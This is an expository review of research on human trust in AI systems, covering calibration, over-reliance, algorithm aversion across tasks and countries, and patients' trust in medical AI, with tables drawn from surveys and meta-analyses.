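# How the setting, the task and the user shape trust in AI systems

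## What trust in an AI means and how to tell whether it is warranted

Researchers in psychology, computer science and human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines, study trust in artificial intelligence. They ask when people accept an AI system's output, when they let it act for them, and whether they are right to do so. These questions arose before today's chatbots, with autopilots, alarms and factory controllers, which people sometimes trusted too much and sometimes too little. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, an automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

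Both cases come from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa. The review defines trust as the attitude that a system will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one could be harmed. AI researchers still commonly use this definition. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) points out that where there is no uncertainty or no risk, a person has certainty and control and does not need trust. Because the definition includes a goal and possible harm, "I trust this AI" is incomplete unless the person also says what they trust it to do and how much they could lose.

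### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several things that people call "trust" in everyday speech. For a phone app that identifies wild mushrooms from photographs, *actual trustworthiness* is how well the app performs and behaves in a given use, such as identifying the species in one particular wood from blurry photographs. *Perceived trustworthiness* is a person's estimate of this, which may be too high or too low. *Trust* is an attitude, here the forager's readiness to depend on the app. *Reliance* is behaviour, here accepting the app's answer and eating the mushroom.

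The quality of an AI system, people's judgment of that quality, their trust in the system and their use of it are only loosely linked, although on the usual account each leads to the next. Everett and colleagues write that engineers can build a safe and reliable system but cannot program trust, because people infer trustworthiness from whatever cues they have. The evidence is mixed, for instance, on whether people trust a system more when its inner workings are easier to inspect, even though this should help them judge it.

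Trust also does not always lead to reliance. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or for whom doing so takes more effort than it is worth. People can also rely on a system they don't trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students expressed little trust in AI but relied on it heavily. Their comments included "It's terrible at math" and "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." A researcher who judged these students' trust only by how often they used AI would wrongly conclude that it was high.

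### Trust in performance and trust in morality

People can also distrust a machine that works well. Better sensors might make autonomous weapons more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly disapprove of using these weapons in military strikes, largely because they see the weapons as less moral. Everett and colleagues therefore separate *performance trust*, the belief that a system is able and reliable, from *moral trust*, the belief that it is ethical and sincere. Two decades earlier, Lee and See made a similar distinction between what a machine does, how it does it, and why its designers built it. Sincerity comes up far more often with chatbots than it did with luggage scanners, because chatbots produce fluent falsehoods that have given them a reputation for "lying".

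Whether performance or morality matters more to trust seems to depend on the system. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint covering 20 AI systems, in which performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for Google Maps and morality was the stronger indicator for autonomous killer drones. This suggests that people may mean different things by "trust" when they rate different systems on a questionnaire. The results are associations between ratings, so they do not show that making a drone more ethical would increase trust in it.

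Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI. They argue that trust requires goodwill or a sense of commitment in the other party, which a machine lacks, so people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that even if this is right, people do treat AI systems as capable of good intentions, and psychologists can study that attitude. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

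### Three layers of trust

Hoff and Bashir reviewed 127 studies of trust in automation and sorted the reasons why trust varies into three layers. *Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which age, culture and personality influence. *Situational trust* is specific to one occasion. For a driver in a partly automated car, it depends on such things as the weather, the manoeuvre (overtaking, say) and the driver's self-confidence, according to *Trust in automated vehicles*. *Learned trust* comes from experience. Hoff and Bashir's model divides it into the trust a person has before using a system and the trust that forms during use, according to *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*.

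Task and stakes belong to the situational layer. The user's personality and culture are dispositional, but expertise is better treated as situational, because the same doctor can be an expert on one question and nearly a novice on the next. Presentation fits best under learned trust, because people see an answer's wording and layout while using the system and draw conclusions about the system from them.

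The boundaries between the layers are not strict. Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, summarise the same model but put features of the system, along with the task, under situational trust. They also show that the evidence behind the model was lopsided, with 31 of the 127 studies covering aids for identifying targets in combat and only 8 looking at the effects of ageing. Most research of that period used specialised equipment and highly trained people, so the layers are more useful for sorting influences than for judging how strongly each one affects someone using a chatbot.

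There is firmer evidence that all these kinds of influence matter for AI in particular. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2023, *Human Factors*), a meta-analysis of 65 articles, found that characteristics of the person, the AI and their shared context all predicted trust. The predictors included the AI's reliability and its resemblance to a human. Everett and colleagues report from the same analysis that performance predicted trust more strongly for plain algorithms and automated vehicles than for social robots and chatbots. Some of the predictors have no bearing on how well the AI works, so a designer could use them to raise people's trust without improving the system.

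### Calibration and specificity

A person's trust in a system should match the system's actual trustworthiness, a match known as *calibration*. A high level of trust is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. People with a trusting disposition can still be well calibrated. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the machine's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

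Calibrating trust to a system as a whole is not enough when the system is good at some things and bad at others. Lee and See use *specificity* to mean how far trust attaches to a particular function or occasion. Someone who trusts a chatbot to summarise a letter but checks its arithmetic shows high functional specificity, while someone who trusts it equally for every task does not. Trust can also be specific in time, rising and falling with the system's capability from one moment or situation to the next.

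In an invented example, an AI answers 100 questions in each of two settings, getting 90 right in setting A and 60 right in setting B. The user accepts 80 of its answers in each. *Over-reliance* means accepting the system's wrong answers, and *under-reliance* means rejecting its right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines both terms the same way. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers that the user accepted, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right answers that the user rejected.

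| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answers: right / wrong | 90 / 10 | 60 / 40 |
| User accepts: right / wrong | 76 / 4 | 48 / 32 |
| User rejects: right / wrong | 14 / 6 | 12 / 8 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |
| Over-reliance | 4 of 10 = 40% | 32 of 40 = 80% |
| Under-reliance | 14 of 90 ≈ 16% | 12 of 60 = 20% |

The user accepts the same share of answers in both settings but behaves differently. In setting A they accept 84% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so they can, to a degree, tell good answers from bad. In setting B they accept 80% of both, and they could have done as well by rejecting every fifth answer without reading it. Of the answers the user acts on, 5% are wrong in A and 40% in B.

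Matching the acceptance rate to the AI's accuracy would not be enough. In setting A, where 90 of the AI's 100 answers are correct, a user who accepted exactly 90 might accept all 10 wrong answers and reject 10 correct ones.

Whether a user's scepticism is worthwhile also depends on the stakes. Suppose the questions in setting A are yes-or-no questions, so that rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one. The user then makes 76 + 6 = 82 correct decisions, whereas accepting every answer would have given 90. The user rejected 6 wrong answers but also 14 right ones, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as rejecting a right one (14 divided by 6). Such scepticism probably isn't worthwhile for film recommendations, but it is for the mushroom app, where one mistake could mean poisoning and the other a lost meal.

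One thing the table cannot show is what the user would have answered alone. If they had already reached the AI's answer, accepting it tells us little about reliance. This is why, in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants first answered by themselves, then saw the AI's advice, then had the chance to revise. Researchers can then count how often people who were wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right held out against bad advice. (Also 20 of the 22 studies tested lay people or online crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise, which limits what they can say about professionals.)

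The user in setting B may have no way of knowing that the AI is wrong 40 times in 100. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters. In one experiment, participants discussed four reasoning questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue either always for the correct answer or always for the wrong one. The model then argued for the wrong answer to a fifth question, which the participant had already answered correctly and with confidence. Participants who had seen the correct answer after each conversation gave in 67% of the time if the model had been right on the earlier questions and 21% of the time if it had been wrong. Among participants who had not seen the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not significant.

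The participants behind that 67% had good reason to trust the model, but they accepted its wrong answer to a question they had got right by themselves. Knowing how good the model was on average had some use, but it did not help them judge that particular answer.

### How researchers measure trust

Researchers most commonly measure trust with rating scales, on which people say how far they agree with statements such as "The system is reliable". They also observe whether people accept the AI's advice, change an answer because of it, or hand the task over to the AI when given the chance. Some record brain activity or other bodily signals. Kohn and colleagues sort these methods by the part of trust each one measures. Ratings can measure perceived trustworthiness and the attitude of trust, while behaviour measures only the risk a person takes.

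The trust scales that Everett and colleagues compare have between 3 and 40 items. Some cover only performance, while others include morality in the same score. According to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, many scales also mix questions about attitudes with questions about intentions. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for the use of generative AI, describes a 12-item scale and a newer three-item one. Scores on both changed when researchers varied how trustworthy a system was, and scores on the shorter scale also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. But people don't always act on their intentions, and a high score cannot show that the trust was warranted.

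Behaviour is also an ambiguous sign of trust. Two people may accept the same answer, one because they think highly of the system and the other because they are in a hurry and have no better option. Acceptance may also reflect the quality of an argument. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, this time with GPT-5, participants gave in to the model in 83% of their first disagreements and to a human adviser in 50%, before either adviser had any track record. Some of this gap may reflect persuasion rather than greater trust in AI, because the model's messages were about four times as long and used far more mathematics. The researchers also had not told participants which kind of adviser they had, though nearly all who had the model guessed.

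Trust ratings and behaviour sometimes agree and sometimes don't. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong relationship between them and others in which they did not match. One of these, an experiment with a conversational bot, introduced the phrase "trust reliance paradox". In the study by Jones and colleagues, participants' ratings mostly followed their reliance. Among participants who got no feedback, however, the ratings reflected differences in the advisers' quality that did not affect whose advice they took.

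## How trust changes with the task

Whether people prefer advice from an AI or a human depends a good deal on what the advice is about. Researchers call a preference for the human *AI aversion* and a preference for the AI *AI appreciation*. Older papers use "algorithm" instead of "AI" because the advice in their experiments often came from a simple statistical formula.

Findings on whether people prefer algorithms or humans at first seemed to conflict. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a summary of this research, describes an influential 2015 experiment in which people forecast how well business-school applicants would do. After seeing an algorithm make mistakes, they preferred human forecasts, even though this made the results worse. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found a preference for algorithms in estimates and forecasts. They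 also noted that other researchers were citing the 2015 study as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although it was about what people do after seeing one fail.

### Objective and subjective tasks

In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) studied how the type of task affects trust in algorithms. They called a task objective if it involves measurable facts, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and depends more on opinion or intuition. People thought algorithms were better than human experts at data analysis and giving directions, which they saw as very objective, but worse at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners, which they saw as subjective.

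The paper covers four online experiments with over 1,400 people and two field studies with over 56,000. In one field study, the researchers ran four Facebook advertisements, each offering either dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), their summary for marketers, gives click rates for dating advice of 2.1% for the human and 0.5% for the algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%.

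In the other field study, researchers tried to raise trust by changing how people saw the task. They ran two advertisements for the same algorithmic dating advice. One was neutral, and the other added that "objective, quantifiable data" are the best way to choose whom to date. The second drew more clicks, according to Boston University.

An experiment on forecasting a stock index tested the same idea under tighter control. Participants who read that share prices depend on numerical indicators scored 0.41 on a measure of reliance on the algorithm, while those who read that feelings and intuition drive prices scored 0.22. Among other participants, who also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions, the corresponding scores were nearly equal, at 0.40 and 0.36. Everyone did the same forecasting task, so the difference came from the descriptions. None of the descriptions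 made the algorithm more accurate, so they improve calibration only if trust was too low to begin with.

The Facebook results are weaker evidence than their sample size suggests. Facebook's software decides who sees which advertisement, so two advertisements may reach different kinds of people. Hardisty, a researcher quoted by UBC Sauder, the business school of the University of British Columbia, says that such tests therefore lack real random assignment. Clicking on an advertisement for dating advice also doesn't show that a person will follow the advice.

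These experiments also reflect when they were done. In 2019 few people had ever talked to a machine about their love life or their savings, and "algorithm" suggested something that computes. More recent evidence for the objective–subjective divide is mixed. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had people evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written each answer. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

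### Capability and personalization

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, offer a different account, based on a meta-analysis of 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and do not think the task needs *personalization*, meaning attention to the particular person. Otherwise, people prefer the human.

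To test this, coders rated the context of each study on both dimensions. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives some examples. Predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting met both conditions. Diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films did not, because they call for personal attention, though AI does them as well as people or better. Running an experiment with human participants needs little personal attention, but the coders did not think AI was good at it.

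The meta-analysis expresses preferences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between people's responses to the AI and to the human, measured in standard deviations. Positive values favour the AI. Where both conditions held, *d* was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Elsewhere it was −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

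Qin and colleagues also give separate figures for each of the four combinations. The figures here exclude eight outliers that they removed. The prediction interval is the range in which about four out of five new effects should fall.

| How the coders saw the context | Samples | Average *d* | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, personalization unnecessary | 46 | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
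| AI more capable, personalization necessary | 14 | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| AI less capable, personalization necessary | 53 | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| AI less capable, personalization unnecessary | 35 | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The evidence that personalization matters depends heavily on the second row, where people preferred the human although AI seemed better at the job, and that row has only 14 samples. Where AI seemed less capable, the need for personalization made no clear difference. If anything, aversion was slightly weaker when personalization was needed. So personalization seems to matter mainly once people think the AI is good enough.

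The paper's supplement also reports a test relevant to the older distinction between objective and subjective tasks. Thirteen coders rated 93 contexts for how much logical reasoning and emotion they involved. Neither rating could replace capability or personalization as a predictor of AI appreciation. Even for highly analytical, unemotional tasks, average appreciation was slightly negative, at −0.17. Where AI seemed capable, the average was 0.07 for unemotional tasks and 0.18 for emotional ones. Where it did not, the average was around −0.5 for both.

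The scheme is harder to apply than it looks in the table, for two reasons. The articles in the meta-analysis date from 2000 to 2022, but the coders judged all the contexts by a later idea of what AI can do, which a participant in 2002 would not have shared. People can also see the same task differently. A recruiter may see ranking CVs as impersonal work that AI does well, as MIT Sloan points out, while the applicants see their applications as very personal.

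### The average and the next case

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from experiments on how consumers respond to AI, with 76,142 participants. On average, people were mildly averse to AI (*d* = −0.21). The average varied with the word researchers used for the machine. It was −0.83 for "robots", based on only 13 effect sizes, and between −0.17 and −0.24 for "systems", "assistants" and "algorithms". Qin and colleagues report nearly the opposite, that AI appreciation is more pronounced for physical robots than for algorithms. The two analyses include different studies, and neither settles whether a body makes people trust a machine less.

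The domains differed too:

| Domain | Effect sizes | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 7 | −0.80 |
| Legal and public safety | 28 | −0.45 |
| Social welfare | 15 | −0.40 |
| Investing and finance | 60 | −0.26 |
| Healthcare | 55 | −0.19 |
| Entertainment and lifestyle | 81 | −0.18 |
| Operations and management | 167 | −0.12 |

The transportation figure is very uncertain because it comes from only seven effect sizes. Aversion was significantly stronger in social welfare and in legal and public safety than in operations and management, but the small differences between healthcare, entertainment and finance could easily be due to chance.

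Average aversion to AI did not differ significantly between objective tasks (−0.19) and subjective ones (−0.26), or between tasks with minor consequences (−0.17) and tasks with serious ones (−0.28). The human alternative mattered more. People were averse to AI when the alternative was an expert (−0.27) and indifferent when it was someone without expertise (0.01). An experiment that compares an AI with a doctor therefore measures something different from one that compares it with a neighbour, even if both are about the same symptom.

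Aversion has also weakened. The average was −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those from 2020 to 2023. For cognitive responses, such as judgments of competence, the later average was 0.02, which indicates no aversion. Feelings about AI remained more negative, at −0.17. Researchers may have changed the tasks and machines they tested over the same years, so a change in people's attitudes may not explain all of the difference.

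Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, and that resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it. The individual comparisons support this only modestly. Aversion was slightly weaker in studies that measured behaviour (−0.14, against −0.23 in those that did not) and in studies where participants' choices had real consequences for them (−0.16, against −0.22 where they did not), but neither difference was significant. Aversion was no weaker in field studies, though these supplied only 21 of the 440 effect sizes.

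The average effect of −0.21 is a poor forecast of how people will receive a new AI service, because individual effects vary widely. Leaving aside chance differences between samples, their estimated standard deviation is about 0.50. A range that should contain 95% of new effects extends about two standard deviations either side of the average, from −1.20 to 0.78. The 95% confidence interval, −0.29 to −0.14, is much narrower because it describes only how precisely researchers know the average, which is based on many results.

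At the bottom of that range people strongly reject the AI, and at the top they clearly prefer it. If the effects follow a bell curve, people would prefer the AI in about one new case in three. Further studies would make the average more precise but would not narrow this range much, because most of it comes from real differences between cases. Knowing more about a case makes it easier to predict whether people will prefer the AI. By the same kind of calculation, the figures from Qin and colleagues imply that when personalization is unnecessary, people would prefer the AI in about four out of five new cases where it seems more capable and about one in six where it seems less capable.

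### Comparing domains within one study

Meta-analyses compare domains across experiments that also differ in their participants, questions and machines. *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025) avoided these differences by asking the same 280 Italians about hypothetical AI systems for insurance, medicine and personal relationships. In each domain, participants read about one system that makes recommendations and one that generates content, and rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

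Trust was highest in insurance, a little lower in medicine and much lower in relationships, the only domain to score below the middle of the scale. People's willingness to follow the AI's advice showed the same order. The researchers had expected participants to trust generative systems more because of the excitement around them, but participants trusted recommendation systems more in insurance and relationships. There was no difference in medicine, perhaps because the generative task there, writing a diet plan, looked much like a recommendation. The study used only one task of each kind per domain, so it is hard to know how much the results reflect insurance or relationships in general rather than these particular scenarios.

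Before giving their ratings, participants read either a history of AI, a technical account of its abilities or, as a control, a recipe for tiramisu. The recipe readers trusted the systems about as much as everyone else. This need not contradict the 2019 experiments, which changed people's view of the task by presenting dating or share prices as a matter of numbers. The Italian participants instead read about AI in general.

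Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked whether people react the same way to the same event in two domains. They showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a patient's leg for a blood clot. In some versions, the technician made two mistakes and corrected them. The technician worked with a reference book, an AI that monitored the scan automatically, or an AI that helped on request. The researchers then combined the results with data from an earlier study of academic advising, for a total of 323 participants.

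Mistakes lowered people's ratings of the human expert in both domains, with no sign that the penalty was larger in medicine. Trust in the AI, which was always right, did not change detectably. The AI's presence affected ratings of the human differently in the two domains. Participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 with automatic monitoring and 4.61 with the book alone, while the corresponding ratings in advising were 5.73 and 5.87. Higher stakes may explain this difference, but the studies also differed in format, as the advising study was interactive and the medical one was a video.

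People also trust the same system more for some tasks than for others. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science. Trust was highest for coding and summarising and lowest for entertainment and for generating citations. This may be partly because some results are easier to check than others. Students can run code to see if it works and compare a summary with the original. One student came to distrust ChatGPT's references after looking them up and finding that they did not exist.

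### Uses of AI and differences between countries

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of trust across uses, a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. Between November 2024 and January 2025, each person answered questions about one randomly chosen subject: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources, or AI in general. The share willing to trust the AI they were asked about was 52% for healthcare, 45% for AI in general, 44% for generative AI and 42% for human resources.

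Healthcare came first in 42 of the 47 countries, even though people in the experiments preferred a human to diagnose them. The results may differ because the survey described a system that doctors use to inform their decisions, so respondents did not have to give up the doctor. In the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, aversion was −0.28 when the AI had extensive autonomy and close to zero (−0.05) when its autonomy was limited.

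Willingness to trust AI varied far more between countries than between uses. It ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria, and averaged 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones. Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments, with stronger AI aversion in countries where more people have degrees and use the internet. But survey respondents with a university education reported more trust than those without one, so the difference between countries does not mean that education makes a person distrust AI.

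Differences in sampling, translation and answering habits may distort the ranking of countries. The survey was online, and Gillespie and colleagues matched their samples to the population by age, gender and region, though not fully in every country. They did not match them by education or internet access. In Nigeria and India 92% of respondents used AI at least every few months, which suggests that the samples were better connected than the public. Professional translators translated the questions, and others translated them back into English to catch errors of wording, but "somewhat willing to trust" may still be a stronger statement in one language than in another. People in some cultures also tend to choose the positive end of a scale whatever the question. These problems affect the high position of healthcare less than the gap between Finland and Nigeria, because healthcare's position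 comes from comparisons within each country.

In the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people who saw AI systems as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, and the share willing to rely on them fell from 52% to 43%. Worry rose from 49% to 62%. The experiments show aversion fading, but mostly over earlier years, since the latest date from 2023. Both trends could hold even over the same years, because the experiments compare AI with a human doing the same job, while the survey measures views of AI on its own. Someone can grow more worried about AI in general and still come to think it reads a contract as well as a lawyer.

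### Capability, trust and hypothetical choices

One objection to the capability account is that it explains very little. Thinking a system capable is already a large part of trusting it, so the finding is close to circular. The coders reduce this problem because they were not the people whose preferences the original studies measured, but they may well have shared the same popular beliefs about what machines are good at.

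The account is still testable. People preferred humans in contexts where AI seemed better but the task seemed personal, which a theory based on capability alone would not predict. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) discuss another consideration unrelated to competence, the loss of control when a person lets an algorithm decide. They studied this in choices about money and romance. Antoniou similarly distinguishes avoiding algorithms because one thinks they are worse from avoiding them because one dislikes choosing them.

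A better test is to tell people how well the AI performs instead of asking what they believe. Across the studies that Zehnle and colleagues pooled, aversion was −0.53 when the AI was worse than the human, −0.23 when the two were equal and −0.11 when the AI was better. People were less averse to AI that performed better, but they were still averse to AI that matched the human and at most indifferent to AI that was better. These comparisons are between different studies, and most of the effect sizes came with no information about performance. Castelo and colleagues also report that people are less likely to believe evidence of an algorithm's superiority when they see the task as subjective. For such tasks, good results may not be enough to make people's trust match the AI's trustworthiness.

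The other objection is that most participants chose between imaginary advisers with nothing at stake. In the meta-analysis of consumer studies, about 85% of the effect sizes did not measure behaviour, and 88% came from studies in which participants had no real stake in their choices. Qin and colleagues found that AI appreciation was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour, and in the consumer studies aversion was also slightly weaker in behaviour. If both results hold up, people favour AI or humans less strongly in their actual choices than in what they say.

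The survey suggests a similar gap between trust and use. More than half of respondents (54%) were unwilling to trust AI or ambivalent about it, but 66% used it regularly, and two in three employees said they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it.

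## Patients and medical AI

The 47-country survey covered AI in healthcare as a single subject. But medical AI includes software that books appointments and software that looks for tumours, and patients trust it more for some tasks than for others.

### What Americans accept from medical AI

*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults conducted in June 2026. For each of eight tasks, respondents said whether they were open to AI working alone, open to it only if a human did a final review, or opposed to any use of AI.

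In CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*, translating for patients was the most widely accepted task. 52% were open to it with human review, 26% were open to AI doing it alone and 12% were opposed. A solid majority also accepted AI for scheduling, though the largest group wanted a human to check the result. More than half were open to AI analysing scans and lab results under supervision. Support was lower for diagnosis and lowest for decisions on insurance claims, where 46% wanted no AI and 5% would let it decide alone.

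In answer to another question, 60% of people said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% said they would be comfortable. The question already includes a doctor, so a human in the loop does not remove the discomfort, as Heath (2026) also notes in *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools*. The Pew Research Center (2023) also found that 60% were uncomfortable in an earlier survey, before most people had used a chatbot.

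The stakes can't fully explain how open people are to medical AI, although Yam and colleagues write that openness depends on them. People were readier to let AI read a scan than handle an insurance claim, even though an overlooked tumour can harm a patient more than a rejected claim. They may also care about whose AI it is. According to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), at least half of respondents had little or no confidence in how insurance companies handle healthcare AI, compared with 25% for doctors. Someone who expects an insurer to use AI to avoid paying lacks moral trust in the insurer, and more accurate AI would not change that. Pew did not test this explanation.

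Patients' views of medical AI also differ by age. In the report's *Appendix*, 68% of adults under 30 are uncomfortable with their doctor using AI, more than in any other age group. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to make patients' health worse rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026. Among people aged 65 and over, the share expecting AI to improve patients' health rose by 8 percentage points to 42%.

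### Doctor, AI or both

Most Americans want their provider to tell them when it uses AI, even for administrative work, according to the Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans say they should be told*. Several experiments have tested how this information affects people's judgment.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed participants four short exchanges in which a patient asks about quitting smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux and gets an answer. Everyone read the same answers, but some participants believed a doctor had written them, some an AI, and some a doctor and an AI together. ChatGPT had actually drafted all the answers, and a doctor had edited them.

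The researchers ran the experiment with 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities, then with 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Both times, participants rated answers labelled "doctor" as more reliable and more empathetic than the same answers with either AI label, though no easier to understand. In the international sample, reliability ratings were 0.28 standard deviations lower for the "AI" label and 0.29 lower for "doctor and AI". The UK participants were also less willing to follow advice if they thought AI was involved.

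The British participants could then save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. The link was saved by 18.5% of those told the source was AI, 19.3% of those told it was a doctor and 22.9% of those told it was both, differences that could be due to chance. The label therefore had no detectable effect on the only behaviour the researchers measured, though saving a link is a much smaller step than taking medical advice.

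A doctor's involvement did not raise the AI's ratings in these experiments, but it did raise trust in a Dutch one. In *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust*, Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026) asked 879 members of a hospital's patient panel to imagine that an app had assessed a mole. Each person saw some results from AI alone and some that a dermatologist had checked. Trust averaged 65.7 out of 100 for AI alone and 76.9 for the checked results, and participants were more inclined to follow the checked advice.

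Differences in study design may explain much of the disagreement. The Dutch participants saw both versions, which made the dermatologist hard to overlook. Each participant in the experiments by Reis and colleagues saw only one label and had nothing to compare it with. The Dutch panel was also older (62.5 on average), and about a fifth had had skin cancer.

Something similar may have happened in the Pew survey, where people could compare eight tasks in a list. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 1,276 adults, any mention of AI lowered ratings of a physician. Trustworthiness was rated 3.88 when the description did not mention AI, 3.66 when the physician used it for administration, 3.62 for diagnosis and 3.61 for therapy. Participants were also less willing to book an appointment when AI was mentioned. None of the differences between the three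 uses was significant. People may distinguish sharply between paperwork and diagnosis when they see both on a list, but react mainly to the word "AI" when they are choosing a doctor.

### Answers without a label

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, studied how people judge medical answers when they do not know the source. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health platform, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer the same questions. Four physicians graded the AI's answers, of which 56% counted as highly accurate and 44% as low in accuracy.

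Three groups of about 100 people read a mix of doctors' answers and both kinds of AI answers. The first group tried to tell the doctors' answers from the AI answers and did about as well as chance. They rated their confidence at almost 4 on a five-point scale, whether they were right or wrong.

The second group rated the answers without any information about their source:

| | Doctor | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
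|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the accurate AI answers as significantly more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors'. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly.

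The title of the published version overstates this evidence. An answer could be placed in the low-accuracy group because three of the four physicians marked it "maybe" accurate, even if none called it wrong. The physicians also knew they were grading an AI. When six others graded the answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Some of the "low accuracy" may therefore reflect the graders' own distrust of AI. The comparison with doctors is also undemanding, since doctors tend to answer such forums voluntarily and may not have given their best, as PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* points out.

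Lay readers hardly separated sound answers from doubtful ones. This finding concerns readers and may well hold for newer models, but the 44% is very weak evidence of how often today's chatbots are wrong.

Readers who cannot check an answer may judge it by whether it sounds right. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, gave 1,502 US adults advice that supposedly came from a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Some of the advice matched common expectations, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Other advice was accurate but surprising, such as treating acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely in this patient's circumstances.

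Participants found the nurse more credible than either AI, but whether the advice was intuitive mattered about as much, and sometimes more. The difference in credibility between intuitive and surprising advice was larger for chest pain than for a question about diet and cholesterol. Some caution about the chest pain advice is sensible, since an unnecessary trip to hospital is much less harmful than an untreated heart attack. But patients who judge advice by its plausibility will tend to reject correct advice that sounds unfamiliar, and to accept familiar-sounding advice even when it is wrong.

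### The fear of being treated as an average case

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) give a well-known explanation of why patients resist AI. Patients worry that an AI will take less account of their particular characteristics and circumstances than a human would, a concern the researchers call *uniqueness neglect*.

Suppose an AI diagnoses a condition correctly in 90% of cases. A patient who considers their own body or history unusual may accept the figure and still doubt that it applies to them. This would help explain why participants in the experiments by Longoni and colleagues were less sensitive to differences in providers' performance when the provider was an AI. They were also less likely to use an AI provider and wanted to pay less for it.

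In several further experiments testing this explanation, resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized, when participants were choosing for someone else, and when the AI only supported a human's decision. Qin and colleagues' findings on tasks that call for personal attention are consistent with this explanation.

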